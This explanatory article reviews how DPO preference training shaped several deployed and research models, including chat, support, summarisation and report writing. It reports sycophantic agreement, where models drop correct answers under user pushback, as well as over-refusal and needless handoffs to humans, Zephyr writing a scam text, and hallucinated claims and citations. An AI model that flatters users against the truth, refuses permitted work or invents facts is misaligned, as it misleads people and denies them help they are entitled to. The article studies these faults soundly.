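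Pairs can also teach a model when to refuse. The refusal is the chosen answer to a harmful request and the rejected answer to a harmless request that sounds harmful. Without such pairs in the dataset, the boundary between answering and refusing stays where earlier training put it. Zephyr, a chat model trained only for helpfulness, complied when its developers asked it to write a scam text message, adding a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

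### Zephyr, the model that made DPO popular

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) trained a competitive chat model from Mistral 7B, a small pretrained model, in a few hours and without any human labels.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their first model made capitalisation mistakes and began answers to simple questions, such as how to clean a car, with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences". The team corrected the capitals, filtered out these phrases and kept about 200,000 conversations.

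For DPO, the team used UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. They paired the top-rated answer to each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random. The final run lasted three epochs, with a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 32 pairs. Runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times Zephyr's size that Meta trained with RLHF, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7%. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics and programming.

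The team also trained Mistral 7B in four simpler ways to see which steps mattered.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Released model: SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Without SFT, the model never properly learned the chat format and would keep printing the markers that separate turns after it had answered a question. This is probably because both answers in a pair have the same format, so comparing them provides almost no information about it. Training the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers lowered both scores, while training it to prefer those answers to worse ones raised both, although the AlpacaEval gain after one epoch was within the margin of error.

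After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, which normally indicates overfitting, but its benchmark scores kept rising until the third epoch. Ranking stored answers is a different task from writing new ones, so accuracy on the training pairs is a poor reason to stop a run. However, when the team had run more than one epoch of SFT beforehand, further DPO lowered the scores.

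Later recipes still run SFT first and DPO second, but they have replaced almost every other part of this one. Tülu 3 used about four times as many prompts and some answers from the model being trained, then added RLVR. In its judged pairs, Olmo 3 always uses the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. One epoch of DPO is now standard. The tests have also aged. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) describes MT-Bench as increasingly saturated, and AlpacaEval's successor corrects for answer length.

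### Meta's social characters

Millions of people use Meta's chat characters. Each training cycle starts from Llama 3.1 70B and runs SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. The DPO stage uses a small dataset of preference pairs on safety and image generation, along with pairs from Llama 3.1. Nie and colleagues call DPO "a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes" and rely mainly on reinforcement learning to raise engagement.

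After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions against the current model for seven days each, typically with 10% of traffic per model. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used them. The versions also differed in their data, reward models and training, so the tests did not measure the effect of the DPO stage separately.

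Another live test came closer to isolating the effect of a DPO loss. Meta first used online DPO for the reinforcement learning stage, then compared it with GRPO, training both from the same checkpoint on the same data. GRPO's engagement breadth was 1.52% higher. The team suggests that GRPO learns more because it uses the scores of all the sampled answers. The test did not measure how much online DPO improved on having no reinforcement learning stage.

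The choice of prompts mattered at least as much. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%.

DPO was also part of the fixes for two faults. Some answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Meta excluded end-of-turn markers from the DPO and online DPO losses, as the Llama 3 team had done with formatting markers, and penalised long answers during reinforcement learning. Together with a method for finding the prompts that caused the loops, these changes cut looping in live traffic by 57.8%. The model also tended to answer Hindi speakers in English. New SFT and DPO data built from live failures, along with extra pairs for the reward model, cut this from 75% to 1.5% of answers on a hard test set. DPO's separate contribution is again unknown.

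The gains in chat quality came with weaker performance in mathematics. The seventh version scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for Meta's standard 70B assistant. Engagement is also an incomplete measure of quality, since people may use a character more without benefiting from it.

### A live test that isolated DPO

Ash is a mental-health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that imitates Ash's users, to find faults before real users encountered them. They used it to generate examples of problems in Ash's answers, then trained three of the chatbot's models on this data with DPO to make the problems less common. A live A/B test compared each model with its version without this training.

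The table shows the percentage of chatbot messages that contained a problem, first in simulated conversations and then in real ones.

| Base of the chatbot model | Simulated, before DPO | Simulated, after DPO | Live, before DPO | Live, after DPO | p-value of live change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.65% | 3.25% | 2.71% | 3.56% | 0.001 |
| Llama | 2.42% | 2.87% | 2.32% | 2.64% | 0.178 |
| GPT | 1.78% | 2.13% | 1.54% | 1.42% | 0.511 |

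DPO made the Qwen-based model about a third more likely to cause a problem. The changes in the other two models could easily be due to chance. These results are good evidence that the intervention failed, but they provide little evidence about how DPO would perform with better data, because all three models learned from the same kind of synthetic examples.

The measurement is also rough, because GPT-5 identified the problems, and a human annotator who checked 100 sessions agreed with only 45% of the problems it flagged. Random errors affect both sides of the test, so they make a real difference harder to detect. The errors would create a false difference only if DPO changed the style of the answers in a way that misled GPT-5.

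The simulator would have given a useful warning. Zhu and colleagues found a significant rise for all three models in simulated conversations, with the largest for the model that got worse in production. They describe the simulated and live results as consistent for every model, but for the GPT-based model the figure rose in simulation and fell slightly in production.

### Customer service

Two teams that build customer-service agents tested preference training offline, with poor results. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles refunds, missing items and late deliveries for a food-delivery platform in seven regions. The agent originally ran on GPT-5.4, which the company wanted to replace with its own 31-billion-parameter model that would learn from corrections to its mistakes.

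Preference optimisation on a small set of these corrections taught the model to hand customers to a human immediately. The tuned model passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 79.0% for the original model, which had no training for the job. A few corrections may have been enough to make handing over the default because it is a short action that is available at any point and rules out later mistakes. SFT on the same data also failed, so the small dataset may be part of the cause.

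The company deployed self-distillation instead. One copy of the model receives the diagnosis of a mistake and its correction, another makes the decision without them, and training moves the second copy's token probabilities towards the first's. This version passed 94.1% of the simulated cases. In live use, customer satisfaction was 1.7 percentage points higher than with GPT-5.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Fully replacing GPT-5.4 cut the cost of serving an order by 70.5%.

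*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports that the model predicted the correct next action 76.0% of the time after SFT. DPO lowered this to 70.0%, and anchored preference optimisation, a related method, lowered it to 68.7%.

In both cases the model had to choose an action, and there was often a right one. Here too, when DPO makes the rejected action less likely, it can shift probability to a third action that is worse than both the chosen and the rejected one. Teams that use DPO on such agents should measure completed tasks and the share of conversations passed to a human, because a judge that reads only the wording of the replies may miss the problem.

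### Why long conversations need their own pairs

*MUSIC* (2025) notes that widely used preference datasets consist mainly of single-turn pairs, or of conversations that differ only in the last answer. A model trained on them learns little about how to use what was said earlier or avoid repeating an explanation.

Graf and colleagues designed a test to separate this weakness from general ability. They took single requests from AlpacaEval and added earlier turns on related subjects, for up to eight user messages in total. The last request still makes sense on its own. The model answers it once with the earlier turns and once without, and GPT-4.1 chooses the better answer. If a model handles long conversations as well as short ones, its answers with the earlier turns should win about 50% of the time. GPT-5 Chat's won 40.2% of the time, so the weakness isn't limited to small open models.

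The team then trained Olmo 3's 7B SFT model with and without additional multi-turn data.

| Training | Multi-turn against own single-turn answers | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.1 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT, plus 10,000 conversations | 42.9 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| DPO, single-turn pairs only | 35.0 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, plus 10,000 multi-turn pairs | 41.2 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
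| DPO, plus 20,000 multi-turn pairs | 44.2 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Multi-turn data helped with both methods, but SFT lost about five points on IFEval and on MMLU, which tests knowledge, while DPO lost almost nothing. The team thinks this is because SFT copies the quality of the new answers directly, whereas DPO depends more on the difference between them.

The team made the conversations with little effort by having GPT-4.1 write paraphrases of an existing prompt or related questions, then placing these before the original prompt. The 20,000-pair set also included conversations in which a language model played the user.

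*AIR* (2025) found much less benefit from pairs with multi-turn contexts. They raised the score on MT-Bench's second turn by 0.7, which the paper calls marginal, and did not help on single-turn tests. The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement. MT-Bench has only two turns and grades each answer on its own, so it can't measure how much worse a model gets as a conversation goes on.

There are two ways to build a multi-turn pair, and *Playpen* (2025), which trains models through dialogue games, uses both. The first pairs a whole successful dialogue with an unsuccessful one that began in the same state, and it produced about 10,000 pairs. The second pairs a single turn from a successful dialogue with a worse response to the same history, and it produced about 86,000.

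The DPO loss suits pairs of single turns better than pairs of whole conversations. The derivation removes the normalising term Z because both answers have the same prompt. In a pair of whole conversations, once the assistant's first answers differ, the user's next messages differ too, so every later turn has its own Z. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) points out that these terms no longer cancel, so methods for whole conversations need a modified loss.

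In single-turn comparisons, a good clarifying question may look worse than an immediate answer because its benefit appears only two turns later. A judge who sees only one turn will probably reject the question, and DPO will then train the model to ask fewer such questions.

### Longer answers

People and LLM judges both tend to favour longer answers, so longer answers win more comparisons. DPO can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a short and a long version of the same answer, the two are equally good, and judges choose the long one 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long version by

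e^(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, that is about 58, so the model would write the long version 98% of the time. Training usually stops well before this optimum but moves the model in the same direction.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues measured the effect in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In their dialogue and summarisation data, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, yet the DPO models wrote much longer answers than either. Their correction adds a length term to the margin:

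margin = β × [log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected)] + α × [length(chosen) − length(rejected)]

In the example, if the long version has 100 extra tokens and α is 0.004, the new term contributes 0.4. This already accounts for the 60% preference, so making long answers more likely would barely reduce the loss. The correction improved win rates by up to 20% when the team controlled for length.

A team can also control answer length through the preference data. The Olmo 3 developers limited the length difference within chat pairs, and Meta filtered its comparisons by differences in length and in the number of emojis. Answers from Meta's characters stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens on average over 15 versions, so answers don't have to grow longer even in a product that Meta optimised for engagement.

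Filtering doesn't remove every source of a stylistic habit. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 steps. The model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so prompts need the same checks as answers.

The simplest way to check whether DPO has made answers longer is to count tokens in answers to a fixed set of prompts before and after training. To check whether the extra text improves the answers, teams use a length-controlled win rate, reported by AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Zephyr's 90.6% win rate is not corrected for length, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours verbose answers even when they may be wrong.

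### Agreeing with mistaken users

A sycophantic assistant agrees with users at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces a large rise in this behaviour to the DPO stage of Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model.

The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected without naming another answer. The 11 objections included "Are you sure?", an appeal to a textbook and a demand that the model admit its mistake. The agreement rate is the percentage of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

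| Model and training | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% |
| More SFT on the chosen answers from the DPO data | 21.3% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| Released model, after RLVR | 33.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% |
| Released Tülu 3 DPO model | 7.0% |
| Tülu 3 with new delta learning pairs | 27.0% |

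DPO does not always increase agreement. Training on Tülu 3's original judged pairs slightly reduced it, but when the researchers kept the prompts and replaced the answers with those of Qwen3-32B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected), it more than doubled. Olmo 3's delta learning pairs come from the same two models. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers, including ORPO and SimPO, raised agreement at least as much as DPO.

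The proposed mechanism starts with how the pairs are labelled. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

r(answer) = log[p_chosen model(answer) / p_rejected model(answer)]

DPO makes a model more likely to write whatever is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. The student was trained to prefer responses from Qwen3-32B, which gave in to 13.6% of objections, over responses from Qwen3-0.6B, which gave in to only 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20 to one.

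The researchers tested this with 15 combinations of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' agreement rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The absolute rate mattered less. Qwen3-14B gave in to 5.3% of objections, fewer than the student did, but pairing it with Qwen3-0.6B raised the student's rate to 36.5%. Llama 3.1 8B gave in to 44.9% and Llama 3.2 1B to 24.2%, yet pairing them produced a student that gave in to only 22.2%.

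Large models are usually both better and more sycophantic than small ones, so the ratio might reflect a difference in ability. The OLMo 2 models help separate ability from sycophancy because the 7B model gives in more often than the 32B. Choosing the 7B model's answers raised the student's rate to 17.9%, while choosing the 32B's left it at 11.9%. This supports the proposed mechanism, though a single model family is limited evidence.

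None of this is visible in Olmo 3's DPO pairs. Only 4% of them are multi-turn conversations. The user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and both answers accept the correction each time. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was usually the rejected one.

Filtering the training data hardly changed the model's sycophantic agreement. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after DPO, then removed up to 60,000 training pairs that pushed it in the direction of that change. Another method for finding the most sycophantic pairs did little better than random selection. Using less data does reduce the effect, to 14.3% with 10,000 delta pairs, but the model also learns less of what the team wanted to teach.

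Reversing the labels cut agreement to 0.6% but badly damaged the model, whose MMLU accuracy fell to 39%. The researchers recommend choosing models with similar agreement rates, or having a judge select answers from a large pool. Using a judge only reduces the problem, since judged pairs still raised Olmo 3's agreement rate from 12.5% to 21.1%.

DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to yield only when the user's objection named no other answer. In a second version of the test, where the user proposed a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the figure after DPO was 96.7%. The finding is also limited to 7B and 8B student models, the only sizes in the study.

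A team can run the same two-turn test after each stage of training, using both kinds of objection. The test should also include questions that the model first gets wrong, where the user then supplies the right answer. Otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

### Needless refusals

Training on safety pairs can make a model refuse too much. If the refusal is the preferred response in most of the pairs that mention a sensitive subject, the model can lower its loss by refusing anything that resembles that subject.

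Meta tracked false refusals, in which a character declines a reasonable request. On internal test conversations, the rate rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and had fallen to around 20% by the fifteenth. On prompts from real users, it fell from more than 20% to under 5%. Nie and colleagues attribute the temporary rises to overcautious safety training. DPO was part of that training, but the figures don't show how large a part.

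Razin and colleagues found that DPO could also make a model refuse less often, through likelihood displacement, even when the training pairs were meant to teach refusals. A useful test therefore includes both harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones with similar wording that it should answer. For an agent that can pass customers to a person, the harmless requests should also be used to check for needless handoffs.

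### Less varied answers

The calculation that explains longer answers also applies to wording. If one friendly opening wins slightly more comparisons than another, DPO can train the model to start nearly every answer with it. Each answer may still look good on its own, so a judge who sees one conversation at a time won't notice the repetition.

Meta found that its chat characters repeated stock phrases, but it did not establish which training stage caused this. "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of answers and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The team wrote a program to remove or reduce such phrases in its supervised fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning prompts, which made the phrases 60% less frequent in live traffic.

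DPO can also restore variety when the preference pairs reward it. The user simulator that Zhu and colleagues built for Ash became repetitive during SFT. They trained a second model to tell real conversations from simulated ones, then used it to find the two least convincing user messages in each simulated conversation. The simulator wrote eight alternatives to each of these messages. The team kept a pair only if the chosen message made the conversation look more real and the rejected one made it look less real.

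| Source of the user messages | Distinct words as a share of all words | Distinct three-word phrases as a share of all such phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.499 | 0.965 |
| Simulator after SFT | 0.382 | 0.867 |
| After one round of DPO | 0.471 | 0.944 |
| After three rounds of DPO | 0.461 | 0.948 |

These results come from a simulated user, but the same approach should work for a chatbot if the judge can compare several of the chatbot's answers at once and mark the repetitive one as rejected.

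To detect a loss of variety, a team can sample many answers to the same prompts before and after DPO, then compare the shares of distinct words and phrases. Counting the most common openings and closings across different conversations also helps, because stock phrases are often easiest to see there.

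## Tuning summarisers and report writers

A document usually has many acceptable summaries, so it is hard to write a single one for a model to imitate, but people can still say which of two is more accurate, more complete or shorter. The original DPO paper tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, among other tasks, and two organisations have since described using preference training in live products. Airbnb retrained the model behind its customer-support notes on support agents' corrections, using a close relative of DPO. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used DPO to train a model that writes literature reports with citations. Both report good offline scores, but their live figures don't isolate the effect of preference training.

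### Three ways for a summary to be good

Anyscale, a company that sells AI infrastructure, warns that SFT may encourage a summariser to invent facts, because the model learns to imitate text that merely seems factual.

Accuracy is only one part of a summary's quality, however. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, measure three qualities as percentages:

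- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that the source supports.
- Completeness is the share of the source's key facts that the summary covers.
- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

Suppose a report has eight key facts and its summary has five sentences. The report supports four of the sentences, so the summary is 80% faithful. The summary includes four of the key facts, so it is 50% complete. Three of its sentences contain those facts, so it is 60% concise.

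DPO improved the faithfulness, completeness and conciseness of summaries more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the human-written summaries that came with their documents, its faithfulness fell from 86.4% to 77.4%. SFT on the best of 13 generated summaries for each document raised faithfulness from 86.4% to 89.4%, but it lowered completeness from 58.3% to 55.1%, and the model copied more sentences from the source. DPO raised all three scores, to 93.1% for faithfulness, 61.4% for completeness and 65.9% for conciseness, with hardly any extra copying.

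PPO did worse than no preference training in the same study. Its reward model was built from the 8B model and may have been too weak for the task, so the result is poor evidence against PPO in general.

### How detailed the feedback should be

Song and colleagues cite a cost of more than $30,000 for detailed human feedback on 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. At that price, feedback on the 125,000 summaries in their dataset would have cost nearly $1.9 million, so they used language models as judges. They compared four kinds of feedback.

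They took 14,000 documents from seven sources, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models, from older specialised summarisers such as BART to GPT-4 Turbo, summarised them. The two simplest versions of the scoring used a Llama 3 model, small in one and large in the other, to give each summary one overall score from 1 to 5. In the third, the large model gave separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In the fourth, it checked the summary sentence by sentence and fact by fact, which produced the percentages defined above.

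Every version used the same rule for building pairs. A chosen summary needed a score of at least 4, or 80% on average, and a rejected one had to score at least one point or 20 percentage points lower. Each version supplied 92,000 pairs for training Llama 3 8B Instruct. People then checked 70 summaries from each resulting model.

| Feedback used for DPO | Judge's correlation with people | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
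|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| One score, 8B judge | 0.36 | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| One score, 70B judge | 0.47 | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Three scores, 70B judge | 0.59 | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Sentence and fact checks, 70B judge | 0.65 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |
| None, Llama 3 70B as the summariser | – | 95.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

The last three columns are human ratings. The most detailed feedback gave the best result for all three qualities, and the 8B model trained on it beat a model almost nine times its size that had not been trained on such feedback. The human ratings are more convincing than the study's automated ones because the automated ones came from the same scoring method that labelled the training pairs. Seventy summaries per model is still a small sample, especially for judging differences of a point or two between the middle rows.

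More accurate labels are only part of the explanation, because the detailed checks also changed which models wrote the rejected summaries. On the coarse scale, the large judge gave nearly every summary from a modern language model a 4 or a 5, so most rejected summaries came from the older summarisers (81% in the version with three scores). Such pairs mainly teach a model to write better than BART, which Llama 3 could already do. With detailed checks, the share fell to 31%, and the pairs included differences between good and mediocre modern summaries. The experiment changed the labels and the mix of writers together, so it can't show which mattered more.

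The number of pairs mattered less, since the first 13,000 brought nearly three quarters of the improvement in the average score and the first 46,000 brought about 95%. A separate run with about 1,000 human-labelled pairs raised the average from 63.2% to 66.6%. These are automated scores from a research experiment, although the team released the best models.

### Airbnb's pairs from agents' edits

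A company whose staff already correct generated text can collect preference pairs without asking anyone to compare summaries. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb does this.

Airbnb's support agents need notes for handing a case to a colleague and for later checks. A fine-tuned Mixtral 8x7B model writes these as short bullet points during the conversation. After each message or phone call, the model checks for new information and returns nothing if there is none. A small classifier removes trivial bullets. Agents can correct the rest, and the corrected versions go into the next prompt, so later bullets build on them.

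The corrections also become training data:

1. The system logs each bullet before and after the agent's edit.
2. An LLM judge checks the edited version for correctness and completeness, and people review a sample.
3. If the edited version fails, a more powerful language model rewrites it using the judge's comments.
4. The judge and human reviewers compare the two versions and keep only pairs with a clear improvement.
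5. The improved version becomes the chosen answer, and the original becomes the rejected one.

The checks are needed because an edit may reflect one agent's taste or the needs of one case. In one example from the paper, an agent changed a bullet about a guest from "expressed his desire to request a refund" to "wanted to refund", which is shorter but less grammatical. Training on every edit would teach the model to copy whatever its most active users type.

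Wu and colleagues name both DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) as methods for using these pairs, but their training details list only ORPO. ORPO uses the same chosen and rejected answers without a reference model. Its loss combines the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer with a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. (An answer's odds are its probability divided by one minus its probability.)

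The SFT part of the loss probably helps with edited notes, because the original and edited versions share most of their words, and ordinary DPO is more prone to likelihood displacement on such pairs. A team that uses DPO on edits should consider adding a likelihood term, as Meta did for Llama 3.

Airbnb first trained the model on 30,000 examples that did not include agents' edits, with one round of SFT and one of ORPO. It then ran another round of ORPO on 8,000 examples from the edits. The table compares the models on 1,200 real conversations, with GPT-4o judging completeness and truthfulness.

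| Model | Completeness | Truthfulness | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral | 0.585 | 0.989 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| After SFT and ORPO | 0.824 | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.879 |
| After ORPO on agents' edits | 0.842 | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.885 |
| GPT-4o | 0.846 | 0.995 | 0.788 | 0.876 |

The edits produced a small but statistically significant gain in the overall score. The first stage accounted for most of the rise in completeness (0.239 of 0.257), and the edits for the remaining 0.018.

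How Mixtral compares with GPT-4o depends on how much weight brevity deserves. Conciseness, defined as one minus the ratio of summary length to conversation length, counts for a third of the overall score, and GPT-4o's notes were longer. On completeness and truthfulness alone, the two models are practically tied. That is still a good result for Airbnb, which estimated the annual cost at $100,000 for Mixtral and $475,000 for GPT-4o.

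Results also varied by language. French notes were less truthful, mainly because the model got numbers wrong, and Spanish notes more often left out the agent's solution.

### Checking the judge

An LLM judge selected Airbnb's preference pairs and scored the results, so its accuracy affects both training and evaluation. The team compared the judge with human annotators on 522 cases, using an expert auditor's labels as the standard. Each annotator label was the majority of three passes.

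| Question | Accuracy, judge / people | Precision, judge / people | Recall, judge / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the note cover the customer's issue? | 97.4% / 95.9% | 94.1% / 65.4% | 59.3% / 63.0% |
| Does it capture the agent's commitments? | 96.5% / 96.5% | 38.9% / 33.3% | 58.3% / 33.3% |
| Is it truthful? | 93.5% / 92.9% | 41.0% / 33.3% | 72.7% / 45.6% |

GPT-4o matched or beat the annotators on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster. These results are a fair argument for replacing the annotators with GPT-4o, but they don't show that the judge is reliable.

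The accuracy is high mostly because faults are rare. If precision and recall refer to detecting faulty notes, as seems likely from the numbers, only about 3% to 6% of the notes had each fault. A judge that approved every note would then be right about 95% of the time. The actual judge missed about 40% of the notes that failed to cover the customer's issue, and 59% of the notes it flagged as untruthful were truthful. With errors this large, the difference between truthfulness scores of 0.995 and 0.996 is not meaningful.

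The judge's prompt also says to mark the commitments as complete if the summary doesn't mention any. The team probably meant this for conversations that contain no commitments. Taken literally, the rule rewards a note for leaving out a promise to the customer, which is one of the worst omissions a support note can have. Testing the judge on a few deliberately damaged notes would catch mistakes like this.

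In live use, the new system cut the time agents spent on a case by 3%, and by up to 9% when at least three agents were involved. Customer satisfaction did not change noticeably. Airbnb compared pilot sites with other sites before and after the launch, using more than 92% of its cases. The other sites still received a summary only at the end of the conversation, so the 3% measures the effect of the whole workflow, including the classifier and notes during the conversation, not the effect of training on edits.

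### Clinical summaries

Faithfulness matters most in medical summaries, and a program can supply the kind of corrections that Airbnb gets from its agents. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to turn a hospital's account of a patient's stay into a plain-language summary for the patient.

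The model writes a draft, and a detector marks statements that the hospital's account doesn't support. The model revises the marked passages and the detector checks them again. This repeats until the detector finds no more errors or the process reaches a fixed number of rounds. The revised summary becomes the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one. The team tried two detectors. One matches medical concepts in the summary with those in the source, and the other is a language model with detailed instructions for finding errors.

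Two clinicians counted the hallucinations (unsupported or wrong statements) in each summary without knowing which model had written it, then settled their disagreements. Two clinicians also rated each summary's quality. The rows for revision and DPO show results for the better of the two detectors.

| Method | Hallucinations | Consistency with source | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
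| Original model | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| SFT on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Detector and revision, without training | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
| DPO on drafts and revisions | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 3.55 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.08 |

SFT nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, although clinicians had written the examples. This is probably because clinicians draw on more than the one section of the record that the model sees. Their summaries include true details that the section doesn't contain, and a model that imitates them learns to add such details by guessing.

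DPO roughly halved the hallucinations without making the summaries less fluent. Revising each summary at the time of use gave more fluent and coherent text, but it requires several model calls per patient, while the DPO model needs one.

Unsupported statements fell from 21 to seven after DPO, but statements that contradicted the source stayed at eight, more than half of the remaining errors. Revision with the same detector had reduced contradictions to one. DPO may have taught the model to leave out doubtful material but not to check what it kept. These counts are small, and the explanation is untested.

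The same procedure cut hallucinations from 26 to 13 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3 4B, but only one clinician checked those summaries. All of this work is a research experiment on one type of hospital note. The labels also contain the detector's mistakes, so if the detector often flags true statements, DPO will train the model to omit them.

### AstaBrief, a report writer in a live product

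Ai2's research platform, Asta, answers scientific questions with reports based on published papers. Wiggers (2026) explains in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* that users often ask for comparisons limited to a particular method or population and return to the reports later. A report that applies a study's conclusions too broadly could therefore mislead them more than once.

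The older version of the feature calls Claude, Anthropic's model, several times to extract quotations from the papers, assign them to an outline and then write each section. AstaBrief, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3-8B, writes the whole report in one pass from the question and the retrieved excerpts.

Ai2 built the preference data for *AstaBrief-8B* by collecting two reports on each of a set of real user questions, according to the model card. Seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reports, some in several steps and some in one. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each picked the better report, and Ai2 kept only the pairs on which they agreed. Ai2 reports 95% agreement between these judges and people.

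Requiring two judges to agree removes many wrong labels. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82% of the pairs, and only 1.2% of those labels would be wrong. Real judges share some biases, and a second judge does little to remove the errors those biases cause. The 95% figure is much higher than Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4, so the pairs may also have been easier to judge.

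Several models wrote the reports, so the preferred report can't be identified by one model's style. But all the reports came from outside models, so the data contains none of AstaBrief's own mistakes.

Ai2 trained AstaBrief on 39,500 examples for SFT and 6,600 for DPO, according to *AstaBrief, Ai2가 공개한, 과학 문헌 인용 보고서를 Claude 기반 모드보다 3.5배 빠르게* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language review of the release. Ai2 considered reinforcement learning but thought it too unstable and expensive, and spent most of the project selecting and filtering data.

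According to Park, the new mode takes an average of 51.1 seconds per report, including the search for papers, compared with 178.5 seconds for the Claude version. It is faster because it uses one pass of a small model, and DPO's role was to help keep the quality acceptable. In offline tests, AstaBrief scored about as well on Ai2's own benchmark as the Claude version and DR Tulu, a research agent that Ai2 trained with reinforcement learning, but it had the lowest average of the three on an outside benchmark, DeepScholarBench. Its citation precision, which measures how often a citation supports the text it accompanies, was 45, against 61 for the Claude version and 63 for DR Tulu.

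That is a serious weakness in a tool whose users need to verify what they read. One possible cause is that each DPO label covers an entire report. If a report with 40 citations wins because it is better organised, DPO makes all of its citations more likely, including the wrong ones. One remedy, suggested by the clinical study, is to find the unsupported citations in AstaBrief's own reports, correct them and use the original and corrected versions as a preference pair.

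Whole-report scores can miss this kind of fault in evaluation too. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, split reports into individual claims and checked them against the retrieved evidence. Strong systems could omit key evidence or attribute claims to the wrong source while their overall scores stayed stable. Hallucinations fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 when only the report writer was replaced with one that extracts facts first and drafts each section from them. This writer is close to the multi-step design that AstaBrief dropped for speed, though the two systems have not been compared directly.

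Park also notes in the review that AstaBrief's recommended prompt lets the model add facts from memory if it marks them as such, so some sentences have no source. Park adds that the example code on the model card loads the SFT model instead of the final one. Ai2 finished most of the training and testing in 2025 and has not repeated the full comparison with newer models.

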